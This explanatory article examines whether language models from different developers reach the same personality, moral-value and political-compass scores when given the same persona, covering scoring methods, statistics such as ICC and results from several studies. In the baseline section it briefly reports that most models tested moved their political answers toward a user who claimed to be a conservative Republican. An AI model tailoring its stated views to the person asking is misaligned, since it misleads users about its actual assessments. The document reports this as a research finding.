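# Do different language models give the same personality and value scores when given the same persona?

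## Persona prompts, the questionnaires and how models score without a persona

A persona prompt is an instruction telling a large language model to answer as a described character. Researchers use these prompts to simulate survey respondents and to test how much a model's expressed traits and opinions can change. They often measure the result with a questionnaire written for people, such as a personality inventory, a survey of moral values or a political test. Personas change the scores, but it is less clear whether the same persona leads different models to similar scores.

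The Political Compass Test (PCT) uses 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", to place a respondent on an economic and a social axis. Any model playing a right-wing libertarian should agree with that statement. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) put this persona through the whole test in 14 languages and many wordings. The most probable answer fell on the right-wing side for 81% of the economic statements in a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and for 62% in a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 of about the same size.

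Models from different developers may score the same when given the same persona, or each model's defaults may still affect its scores. To tell which, we need to know what goes into the prompt, how the questionnaires turn answers into scores, and how each model scores without a persona.

### What goes into a persona prompt

The prompt usually contains a description of the character, an instruction to answer as that character, the questionnaire item and a rule about the form of the answer. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues, 2024), for example, the rule was to answer with a single number from 1 to 5 and no other text. Some researchers send each item in a separate call so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, while others send items in batches. The description of the character varies most, and four kinds are common.

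A trait description states how strongly the character shows certain traits, usually the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness (compassion and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood). *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) presents a prompt format that sets an intensity for each of the five. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) gives the model a manager's scores for moral values, from 0 to 10, and asks it to embody that person. Prompts like these come close to supplying the answers. If the prompt describes the character as very anxious and the questionnaire measures anxiety, two models can agree just because both followed the instruction.

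When a persona is a role or biography, the model has to infer whatever the description leaves out. For example, "a night-shift nurse who restores old radios" doesn't specify a position on obedience to authority, so models have more room to differ on it.

Demographic profiles list attributes such as age, gender, education, occupation and income. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a method that first draws each person's attributes from census data, so that the simulated population matches the real one in aggregate, and then has a language model expand them into a detailed description. The expansion is included because existing datasets hold disconnected fragments of information about people, as *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out. It complicates comparisons between models, since the tendencies of the model that wrote the descriptions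 enter every persona the other models receive.

A persona prompt can state a character's politics in a single phrase. Debevc and colleagues used both short labels and longer descriptions that spelled out the character's economic and social principles. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used five labels from Argentine politics, including *peronista* and *radical*. A label without a description relies heavily on the model's background knowledge. In Argentina, for example, a *radical* is a supporter of a long-established centrist party.

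All four kinds describe the character the model plays. A prompt can also describe the person asking, as when a user says he is a conservative Republican and asks for the model's view. That is a different manipulation, but it also shifts political scores substantially.

Many persona experiments need too many characters to write by hand, and several take them from PersonaHub. Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab built this collection to make synthetic training data more varied. They gave a language model pieces of web text and had it describe the sort of person likely to read or write each one. *Polypersona* (2025), which uses the collection to study synthetic survey answers, reports its full size as one billion personas, and *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists the public release at 200,000. Most entries are roles or biographies. They don't describe real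 individuals, so there are no true questionnaire scores to compare against, and an experiment can only show whether two models portray a character alike, not whether either portrayal is accurate.

### How the questionnaires produce a score

Big Five inventories are self-report questionnaires in which the respondent rates statements about itself, usually from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, describes the Big Five Inventory (BFI) as 44 statements, with each trait score the average of the ratings for that trait's statements. The BFI's successor, the BFI-2, has 60 statements, and the IPIP-NEO-120 has 120, or 24 per trait.

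Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. For example, the IPIP-NEO-120 item "I believe that I am better than others" is a reversed item for modesty, which is part of agreeableness, so the scorer subtracts the rating from 6. A model that answers 2 ("disagree a little") gets 4 points towards agreeableness. If a boastful persona raises the answer to 5, the item gives 1 point, and the average over the 24 agreeableness items falls by 3/24, or about 0.13. Reverse-keying also guards against a respondent who agrees with everything. On a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, answering 5 every time gives an average of 3, the midpoint.

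The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items in two sections. The first asks how relevant various considerations are to the respondent's judgments of right and wrong, and the second asks how much the respondent agrees with moral statements. Both use ratings from 0 to 5. Each of five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) has six items, and its score is their average. None of the items is reverse-keyed, so indiscriminate agreement raises all five scores. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa and colleagues (2025) found that, averaged over the models they tested, one persona raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations.

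Value surveys measure what matters to a person in life. In the best known, Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The classic version gives scores for ten values, including power, security and benevolence. Because some respondents give high ratings to everything, researchers commonly subtract the respondent's average rating over all items from each value score. The resulting centred scores show the respondent's priorities. A centred score of +0.8 for benevolence means that the respondent rated benevolence 0.8 points above its own average, so two models with quite different raw ratings can have identical priorities.

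The PCT works differently again. It offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and, as *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) notes, there is no neutral option. Each answer carries a weight on one of the axes. In the scoring that Levy Yeyati and colleagues apply, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. The sums then become coordinates:

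economic score = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

Both axes run from −10 to 10. Negative means left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one.

The test's owners do not publish the weights. Debevc and colleagues recovered them by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the public website and fitting a linear model to the coordinates it returned. The model predicted the coordinates of unseen sheets to within a few thousandths of a point. By their estimates, changing an answer from one extreme to the other on an economic statement, such as the one about free markets, shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same change on a social statement shifts the social coordinate by 0.47.

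Results from different questionnaires are easy to misread side by side because their scales have different ranges. A half-point gap between two models is an eighth of the range on a five-point Big Five inventory, a tenth on the MFQ and a fortieth on the PCT.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers make a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice and has no settled manner of its own. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements, often from human raters, about which of two answers is better. Developers use overlapping web text in the first stage but make their own choices in the second, so there is reason to expect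 both similarities and differences between model families. The training data for both stages may also have a political slant. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left-right classifier over English pre-training and post-training data and found that most of the political content leaned left.

### Scores without a persona

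A baseline score is the score a model gets when no one assigns it a character. Some baseline prompts still contain a minimal persona. One of the two prompts that Sorokovikova and colleagues used told the model to answer as if it were a person, because some models otherwise replied that an AI cannot rate itself. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, also told their models to respond as a human taking a personality test.

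With that allowance, models without a persona usually score high in agreeableness and conscientiousness and low in neuroticism on the Big Five. Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave reworded versions of several inventories to two GPT and three Llama models. The table compares their IPIP-NEO results with older ones from Sorokovikova and colleagues, who used a longer version of the same inventory. The last column shows neuroticism scores on the BFI, from Bhandari and colleagues only.

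| Model | Source | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Neuroticism (BFI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sorokovikova and colleagues | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Sorokovikova and colleagues | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | Sorokovikova and colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | – |
| GPT-4 | Bhandari and colleagues | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Bhandari and colleagues | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
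| Llama 3 8B | Bhandari and colleagues | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bhandari and colleagues | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bhandari and colleagues | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Llama 2 differs from the other models in scoring near the midpoint on every scale. The three later Llama models score much like the GPT models, at least on this inventory.

Low neuroticism is the least certain part of the pattern, because the same five models score at or above the midpoint on the BFI. More recently, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, including recent GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek releases. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire not based on the Big Five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna scored lowest. The language,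 instrument and prompt all differ from the English studies, so this result does not overturn them, but "low neuroticism" should be read as a finding about particular inventories. Researchers also dispute what any of these scores measure in a language model.

Scores without a persona also differ across model families. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave the BFI-2 to six small open models at 21 settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. The models differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism. In the studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, Gemini and Qwen models scored high in agreeableness, while Claude models scored only moderately. Many of those models are now several generations old.

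The evidence for the political pattern comes from more recent models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the PCT, without a persona, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. In English, all five scored in the left-libertarian quadrant, with economic scores between −6.3 and −4.9 and social scores between −6.1 and −3.9. Across English, Spanish and French, 14 of the 15 placements fell there; the exception was GPT-3.5 in French. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found a left lean on the PCT in GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. On their own scale from −2 to 2, five of the six scored between −1.23 and −1.10, and Llama 4 Maverick was closer to the centre at −0.42. But the lean depends on who seems to be asking, and five of the six models moved to the right of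 the midpoint when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

Other methods give similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that models took centre-left, liberal-progressive positions on votes from three countries' parliaments. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but not by a statistically significant margin. When a very small model scores near the centre of the PCT, the score may not reflect centrist views. Debevc and colleagues found that the answers of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 pointed left and right about equally often whatever persona it had, which suggests that it was barely responding to the statements.

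So models from different developers often score alike without a persona, and their agreement under a persona may not be due to the persona. Two models that already score as agreeable and conscientious will produce similar scores when told to play a kind, well-organised schoolteacher, but they would have done so without the instruction. To see whether a persona brings models closer together, we have to compare the gap between their scores with the persona to the gap without it. For the Gemma and Qwen models that played the right-wing libertarian, 61% of Gemma's economic answers and 65% of Qwen's fell on the left with no persona, a gap of 4 percentage points. The persona moved both models to the right but widened the gap to 19 points.

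## What it would mean for different models to reach the same score

The right-wing libertarian persona moved Gemma's and Qwen's scores in the same direction but left them further apart than before. Saying that a persona works the same way on two models could mean that it moves both scores in the same direction, that both models rank a set of personas in the same order, or that both give each persona the same score. Here, Gemma and Qwen agreed in the first sense but not the third.

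### Direction, order and number

We check direction by comparing each model's score under the persona with its baseline. This test is easy to pass, since a move of 0.1 points counts as much as a move of 2. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time and measured how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. They tested 57 attributes on seven small open models, each before and after post-training. The shifts generally kept their direction after post-training, but their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the original.

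Comparing the direction in which scores move can also suggest that models disagree when they don't. If two models have baselines of 4.0 and 3.0 and a persona moves both to 3.5, one score falls and the other rises, even though both end up the same. The comparison is informative only when the persona's score is well above or well below both baselines.

The usual statistic for comparing how two models order the personas is the Pearson correlation, computed across personas. It is close to 1 when the personas that score high on one model also score high on the other and the gaps between scores are roughly proportional. A rank correlation tests the order alone. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* gives an example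 in which one person rates three images 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, although the two people's ratings differ by four points on every image.

Testing for the same number takes a different statistic, the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. With personas as the things being rated and models as the raters, that gives:

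absolute-agreement ICC = persona variance / (persona variance + model variance + remaining variance)

In the image example, the variance between images is 1, the variance between the two raters is 8 and the residual variance is 0, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 1/9, or 0.11. A second version, the consistency ICC, leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, so here it is 1. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others.

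The right statistic depends on how the scores will be used. As *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out, a researcher who wants only the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces needs raters to agree on the order, while one who selects every face above a fixed score needs them to agree on the scores themselves. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) measured absolute agreement between its human graders but only consistency among its four models, on the grounds that the models were not interchangeable samples from a larger population. The same choice arises in persona experiments. A researcher who wants to know which of 50 personas cares most about authority can use a model that scores every persona half a point too high, but one who replaces one model with another halfway through a study needs both models to give the same scores.

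The correlation should also be calculated across personas, separately for each scale. Correlating two models' answers across many questions, or across all five traits at once, mostly measures the fact that some questions get high answers from nearly everyone. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, scored GPT-4.1's predictions of how 1,728 real people would answer 133 survey questions. The model's average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the people's average. After they subtracted each question's average, the model's predictions correlated with individual people's answers at only about 0.21. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports a similar problem in comparing models' judgements of stories. Patterns common to all the models raised correlations to above 0.8, while the differences between models appeared in the stories on which they disagreed.

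### The parts of a score

All of these statistics come from one model of how a score is built up:

score = grand mean + persona effect + model effect + persona-by-model interaction + noise

The grand mean is the average score over every persona and every model. The persona effect is the difference between a persona's average over all models and the grand mean, and the model effect is the difference between a model's average over all personas and the grand mean. The interaction is how far a model's typical score on one persona differs from what the grand mean and these two effects predict. Noise is the variation when the same model gets the same prompt again. Suppose the grand mean for extraversion is 3.0, the average for a shy librarian persona is 1.2 below it, and one model's average is 0.3 above it. If that model typically scores 0.2 lower than predicted on the librarian, and noise adds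 0.1 on a particular run, its score is 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.0.

If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and each part's variance share is its variance divided by that total. Models give the same score for every persona only if the model effects and the interactions are both zero. If only the interactions are zero, the models rank the personas in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but some models score higher than others on every persona.

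A model effect can have more than one meaning. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats the corresponding effect for human raters as ambiguous, because a person who gives high ratings may find everyone attractive or may just prefer the upper end of the scale. Similarly, a model that scores 0.3 higher on agreeableness could be portraying kinder characters or avoiding the lowest numbers.

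The interaction is ambiguous in a different way. Test designers usually count it as measurement error, but *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* explains that the same calculation can be used to study the interaction itself. Here, it is part of the answer to whether models agree when given the same persona.

### How much of the baseline gap remains

Variance shares don't use the baseline scores at all, so they can't show whether a difference under a persona is left over from a difference that was already there. A regression can:

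score under a persona = persona constant + b × baseline score + error

Each persona has its own constant, and b is the baseline carry-over. If b = 0, a model's baseline doesn't help predict its score under the persona, and the regression predicts the same score for every model. If b = 1, the persona moves every model by the same amount, so the whole baseline gap between models remains.

Models can still disagree when b is low, because a low b only means that the remaining differences are unrelated to the baselines. Those differences go into the error term and can be large. Two models are also too few to estimate b properly. The gap between Gemma and Qwen grew from 4 percentage points to 19, which would make b almost 5. But their baselines were nearly equal, so little of the final gap could have carried over from them, and most of it must come from how strongly each model responded to the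 persona.

Suppose two models have baselines of 4.0 and 3.0 on a 1 to 5 scale, with b = 0.2 and no error. A persona with a constant of 0.8 gives the first model a score of 0.8 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 1.6 and the second 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.4. We call the average of these scores, 1.5, the persona's target. The gap between the models has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2, and it would be 0.2 for any other persona too. The table shows the variance shares when these two models play three personas with very different targets, and when they play three with similar targets.

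| Persona targets | Model with baseline 4.0 | Model with baseline 3.0 | Gap | Persona share | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 | 1.6, 3.1, 4.6 | 1.4, 2.9, 4.4 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 | 0.2 | 40% | 60% |

In both rows each model is 0.1 away from the average of the two, so the model variance is 0.1² = 0.01. With the widely spaced targets, the persona effects are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and their variance is (2.25 + 0 + 2.25) / 3 = 1.5. The model share is then 0.01 / 1.51, or about 0.7%. With the closely spaced targets, the persona variance is only 0.0067, and the same 0.01 becomes 60% of the total. (These are shares of the squared deviations in the table itself. Software that treats the models and personas as samples from larger populations corrects for how few there are, and on tables this small its percentages can be quite different.)

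So the model share can go from negligible to dominant without any change in how the models behave. The absolute-agreement ICC has the same weakness and falls from 0.99 to 0.33 between the two rows. Medical researchers know this effect well. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that choosing participants with larger age differences would raise the ICC without improving the scanner. Writing personas for the two ends of a trait raises it in much the same way. When a study reports that personas account for nearly all the variance and models for almost none, as some in the next section do, the first thing to check is how far apart the personas were.

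The share of variance explained by the model also depends on which models are compared. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), Roytburg and Ippolito simulated a small social network whose users were personas played by five open models, and measured how many comments each user's posts received. When two models shared the network, the model behind a user explained 10.2% of the variance in comments. This share fell to 2.3% when all runs with GLM-4 were left out, and rose to 25.2% when the runs with Magistral Small were left out instead. The same arithmetic applies to questionnaire scores, so a variance share describes only the personas and models tested and should be reported with the gap in scale points.

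### Models that respond by different amounts

In the example above, one model scored slightly higher on everything. Models can also differ in how much their scores change with the persona. Suppose three personas (timid, average and outgoing) score 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for extraversion when model A plays them, and 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 when model B does.

| | Timid | Average | Outgoing | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
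| Model A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Persona's average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Interaction for A | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | |
| Interaction for B | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | |

The two models' scores put the personas in the same order and correlate perfectly. Both models average 3.0, so the model effect is zero. But their scores differ by one point on two of the three personas, which is five times the gap in the carry-over example. The persona effects are −1, 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.667. The interactions are ±0.5 in four cells and 0 in the other two, with a variance of 0.167. The personas therefore account for 80% of the total variance and the interaction for 20%. If both models had a baseline of 3.0, there would be no gap to carry over, and the carry-over regression could miss this disagreement completely.

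Suppose an analyst instead fits a simpler statistical model, score = grand mean + persona effect + model effect + residual. The persona share is still 80% and the model share is zero. The other 20% becomes part of the residual, which readers tend to take for random variation. They would conclude that the choice of language model makes no difference and that the scores are somewhat noisy, even though A and B might return exactly these numbers on every run.

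Some published analyses use the simpler statistical model, which has no interaction term. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven language models play adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and fill in a symptom scale from 0 to 36. They define the residual as including unmodelled effects, but in their results they interpret it as fluctuation between conversations under identical conditions. Their averages suggest that some of it is disagreement between language models. GPT OSS 120B scored 6.4 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the moderate persona (22.1 against 15.7) but 0.8 points lower on the high persona (28.6 against 29.4). A single effect for each language model, constant across personas, can't produce both differences. *Measure what Matters* (2025), which fitted a similar statistical model to persona answers on situational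 judgement tests, explicitly warns that its residual probably contains interactions between personas and scenarios.

In the worked example, model A always moves three times as far from 3.0 as model B does. If real models differed this consistently, a researcher could measure the multiplier once and correct for it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a single multiplier could describe how post-training changes a model, and often it couldn't. In OLMo-3, an open model, the first stage of post-training strengthened the persona's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. The researchers also applied patterns of multipliers from one pair of models to another pair. With one adjustment for overall strength, the borrowed patterns predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair in 40 of 42 cases.

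### The ends of the scale

A questionnaire can't record a score beyond its lowest or highest value, so an extreme persona can make different models score the same. Suppose a persona pushes the earlier models, with baselines of 4.0 and 3.0, down by 3 points each. Without limits they would reach 1.0 and 0.0, still a point apart, but on a scale that starts at 1, both score 1.0. The regression would give b = 0 for this persona, even though the whole gap would have remained on a longer scale. Statisticians call this a floor effect, or a ceiling effect when it happens at the top of the scale.

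The ADHD scores that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues collected in December 2025 follow this pattern at the bottom of the scale. Without a persona, the seven models' averages ranged from 7.9 to 17.9. With the low-symptom persona, they all fell between 0.02 and 2.3. With the moderate persona, they spread out again, from 15.7 to 22.1. Random variation also shrank near the bottom of the scale, most visibly in Gemini 3 Pro, whose standard deviation was 0.14 with the low-symptom persona and 5.25 with the moderate one.

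A score close to zero is correct for the low persona, because the prompt described someone who generally has no symptoms, so the models' agreement on it shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact. But a floor effect and real agreement look alike at that end of the scale. Personas in the middle are a harder test because models can differ in both directions, and averaging them with extreme personas makes the models look closer than they are on the middle ones. The limits of the scale also create an interaction between model and persona, because a gap that exists for moderate personas disappears for extreme ones.

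### Why each prompt needs several runs

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A single run for each combination of persona and model (a cell) can't distinguish a stable peculiarity of that combination from an accident. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which measures how reliably language models score other systems, notes that with one run per cell, the highest-order interaction and the residual "are not separately identified". It used three runs instead. The variation among repeated runs gives an estimate of the noise. If the variation between cells that remains after accounting for the persona and model effects is larger than noise can explain, the excess is interaction.

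Data on people give the clearest example of how much this can matter. Ahn and colleagues asked 2,058 participants the same survey questions on two occasions, subtracted each question's average, and divided the remaining variance into three parts. A person's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4%, stable reactions of particular people to particular questions for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%. If the participants had answered only once, the stable reactions and nearly all of the noise would have been combined in a single residual of about 92%, which would have looked random even though most of it was stable.

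Telling whether two models' averages differ also requires repeated runs. In the ADHD experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7.9 without a persona and Grok 4.1 averaged 12.4. But DeepSeek's individual runs ranged from 0 to 17 and Grok's from 5 to 20, so one run of each could easily have put them in the opposite order. With about 50 runs of each, the uncertainty in the difference (its standard error) is about 1 point, so a difference of 4.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. More runs reduce the noise in an average but don't change a real difference between models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction for evaluations in general.

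The number of runs needed varies by model. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) took three writing samples for each persona and calculated how much of the variation in seven text features came from differences between personas rather than from sampling noise. The average share was about 50% for Qwen3-4B and 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. Three runs per persona may be enough to compare two models as steady as Qwen3-4B, but a model as noisy as MiniMax-M2-Her needs many more to distinguish a real gap between its score and another model's from sampling noise.

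## Experiments with Big Five and clinical trait scales

Much of the evidence on personality scores comes from trait prompts, which describe the same traits the questionnaire measures and so should make it easy for models to agree. Different models' scores usually shift in the same direction, often by a large amount, but the scores they reach still differ, sometimes by more than a point on a five-point scale.

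### Trait prompts in nine steps

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt that sets one Big Five trait to one of nine levels. The prompt draws on 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and adds qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". A character at the lowest level of openness, for example, is "extremely unanalytical" and "extremely uninquisitive". Each prompt also contained a few everyday facts, such as a liking for gardening. With five traits, nine levels and 50 sets of facts, each model played 2,250 characters and answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO as each one.

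The work began as a preprint in 2023. Later revisions added newer models such as GPT-4o, so the results mix several generations of models. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

In 11 of the 12 models that received these prompts, the rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the score averaged at least 0.80 over the five traits, so nearly all the models put the characters in roughly the right order. The models differed much more in how far their scores moved. The table gives the median score at the lowest and highest levels of each trait for five of the models. The last column gives the distance between the two medians, averaged over the traits, out of a maximum of 4.

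| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.32–3.10 | 2.33–3.27 | 2.57–3.42 | 2.75–3.44 | 2.62–3.25 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.16–4.40 | 2.23–4.47 | 1.86–4.58 | 1.55–3.83 | 1.74–4.05 | 2.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.38–4.43 | 1.62–4.29 | 1.73–4.33 | 1.84–3.74 | 1.63–3.72 | 2.46 |
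| GPT-4o mini | 1.05–4.64 | 1.31–4.41 | 1.37–4.33 | 1.52–4.33 | 1.10–3.38 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02–4.90 | 1.07–4.66 | 1.23–4.85 | 1.27–4.60 | 1.12–4.42 | 3.54 |

Mistral 7B Instruct's scores changed little with the persona. Its extraversion scores correlated at 0.80 with the level in the prompt, but the most and least extraverted characters scored less than a point apart. The stronger models also disagreed at the extremes, and the gaps varied by trait and between the low and high ends, so no single correction per model would remove them. With "extremely" low agreeableness, Mixtral scored 2.23 and GPT-4o scored 1.07, but at the high end they were only 0.19 apart. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o at the low end of openness but scored a full point lower at the high end.

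Size explains part of the difference. Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest Google model in the study, had the widest average distance, at 3.67. The smallest models (Flan-PaLM 8B, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct) averaged about 2 or less.

Training also matters, but the study can't show how much it affects the response to a persona. Serapio-García and colleagues first checked whether each model's answers were consistent enough to score, partly by correlating its IPIP-NEO results with its BFI results. The average correlation was about zero for the Llama 2 models that had only been pre-trained, and between 0.59 and 0.82 for the chat versions of the same models. The researchers therefore gave the nine-level prompts only to models with further training, so the study doesn't show how closely pre-trained models from different developers would agree.

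Setting all five traits at once was harder. Serapio-García and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of lowest and highest trait levels and again measured the distance between the medians. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 3.54 to 2.52 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 2.46 to 0.98, so the two models differed more than they had with one trait at a time. When told to show extremely low neuroticism, Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median of 3.79, well above the midpoint, compared with 2.08 for GPT-4o. Real characters have more than one trait, so these results are probably a better guide than the table to how closely these models would agree on a realistic persona.

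### Some models separate traits that others don't

Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, compared models from three developers on the 44-item BFI. They told each model to simulate a high or low level of one trait and then gave it only the items for that trait. None of the four models separated high from low consistently on all five traits, and each was better at some than at others:

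| Model | Traits on which high and low prompts gave clearly different scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Openness, conscientiousness |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Agreeableness, neuroticism |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Extraversion |
| GPT-4o | Extraversion, agreeableness |

This result is much weaker for GPT-4o than in the nine-level experiment, where its high and low scores were at least 3.3 points apart on every trait. The inventories differ, but the prompts may matter more. A long list of adjectives such as "unanalytical" and "uncreative" defines low openness, whereas the model must infer its meaning when instructed only to simulate a low score.

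Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, also found that the form of the prompt mattered. They tried four kinds of role-play prompt on nine models, including GPT-4, Qwen-Turbo and two Llama 3 models. A purpose-built personality prompt and its reverse changed BFI scores more than a plain instruction or a list of keywords did. For example, the purpose-built prompt raised Mixtral 8x7B's neuroticism from 2 to 5. But the main results are averages over all nine models, so they show that the prompts work in general, not whether the models agreed.

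### Personas built from questionnaire answers

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models completed questionnaires instead of trait descriptions. They used the EPQR-A, which has 24 yes-or-no items. It has scales for extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism, and a fourth that detects answers meant to make a good impression. Each scale runs from 0 to 6. People who score high on psychoticism tend to be aggressive and antisocial. The trait isn't one of the Big Five, and the scale doesn't measure psychosis.

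The experiment used 826 sets of questionnaire answers that GPT-4o had produced in an earlier study. Five models each read every set, wrote a description of the person who might have given those answers, and then filled in the questionnaire as that person. The researchers also made two altered copies of the answers, one with maximum neuroticism and one with maximum psychoticism. A model that preserved all the information would score 6 on the altered scale. The table shows the average scores for personas built from the original and altered answers.

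| Model | Psychoticism, original | Psychoticism, maximised | Neuroticism, original | Neuroticism, maximised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 5.51 | 3.31 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 4.75 | 3.06 | 5.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 4.50 | 3.49 | 5.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.38 | 2.75 | 2.42 | 3.94 |

The maximum-psychoticism scores range from 2.75 to 5.51, which is almost half the scale. Differences in the original scores don't explain this, because Claude started lowest and ended highest, and Llama 3.2 3B did the opposite. Claude's score moved about three and a half times as far as Llama 3.2 3B's. The neuroticism scores of Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B are all within 0.1 of the maximum, where any differences between them would be hard to see. The other two models score about two points lower.

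The models weren't playing identical personas, though, because each one wrote its own descriptions. Claude made 97% of its characters non-binary when it wrote them from answers with maximum psychoticism, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and fewer than 1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to gender identity and regard the pattern as a likely stereotype. Because the descriptions differed, the experiment can't show whether a low psychoticism score means that the model wrote a milder character or that it answered mildly as a harsh one.

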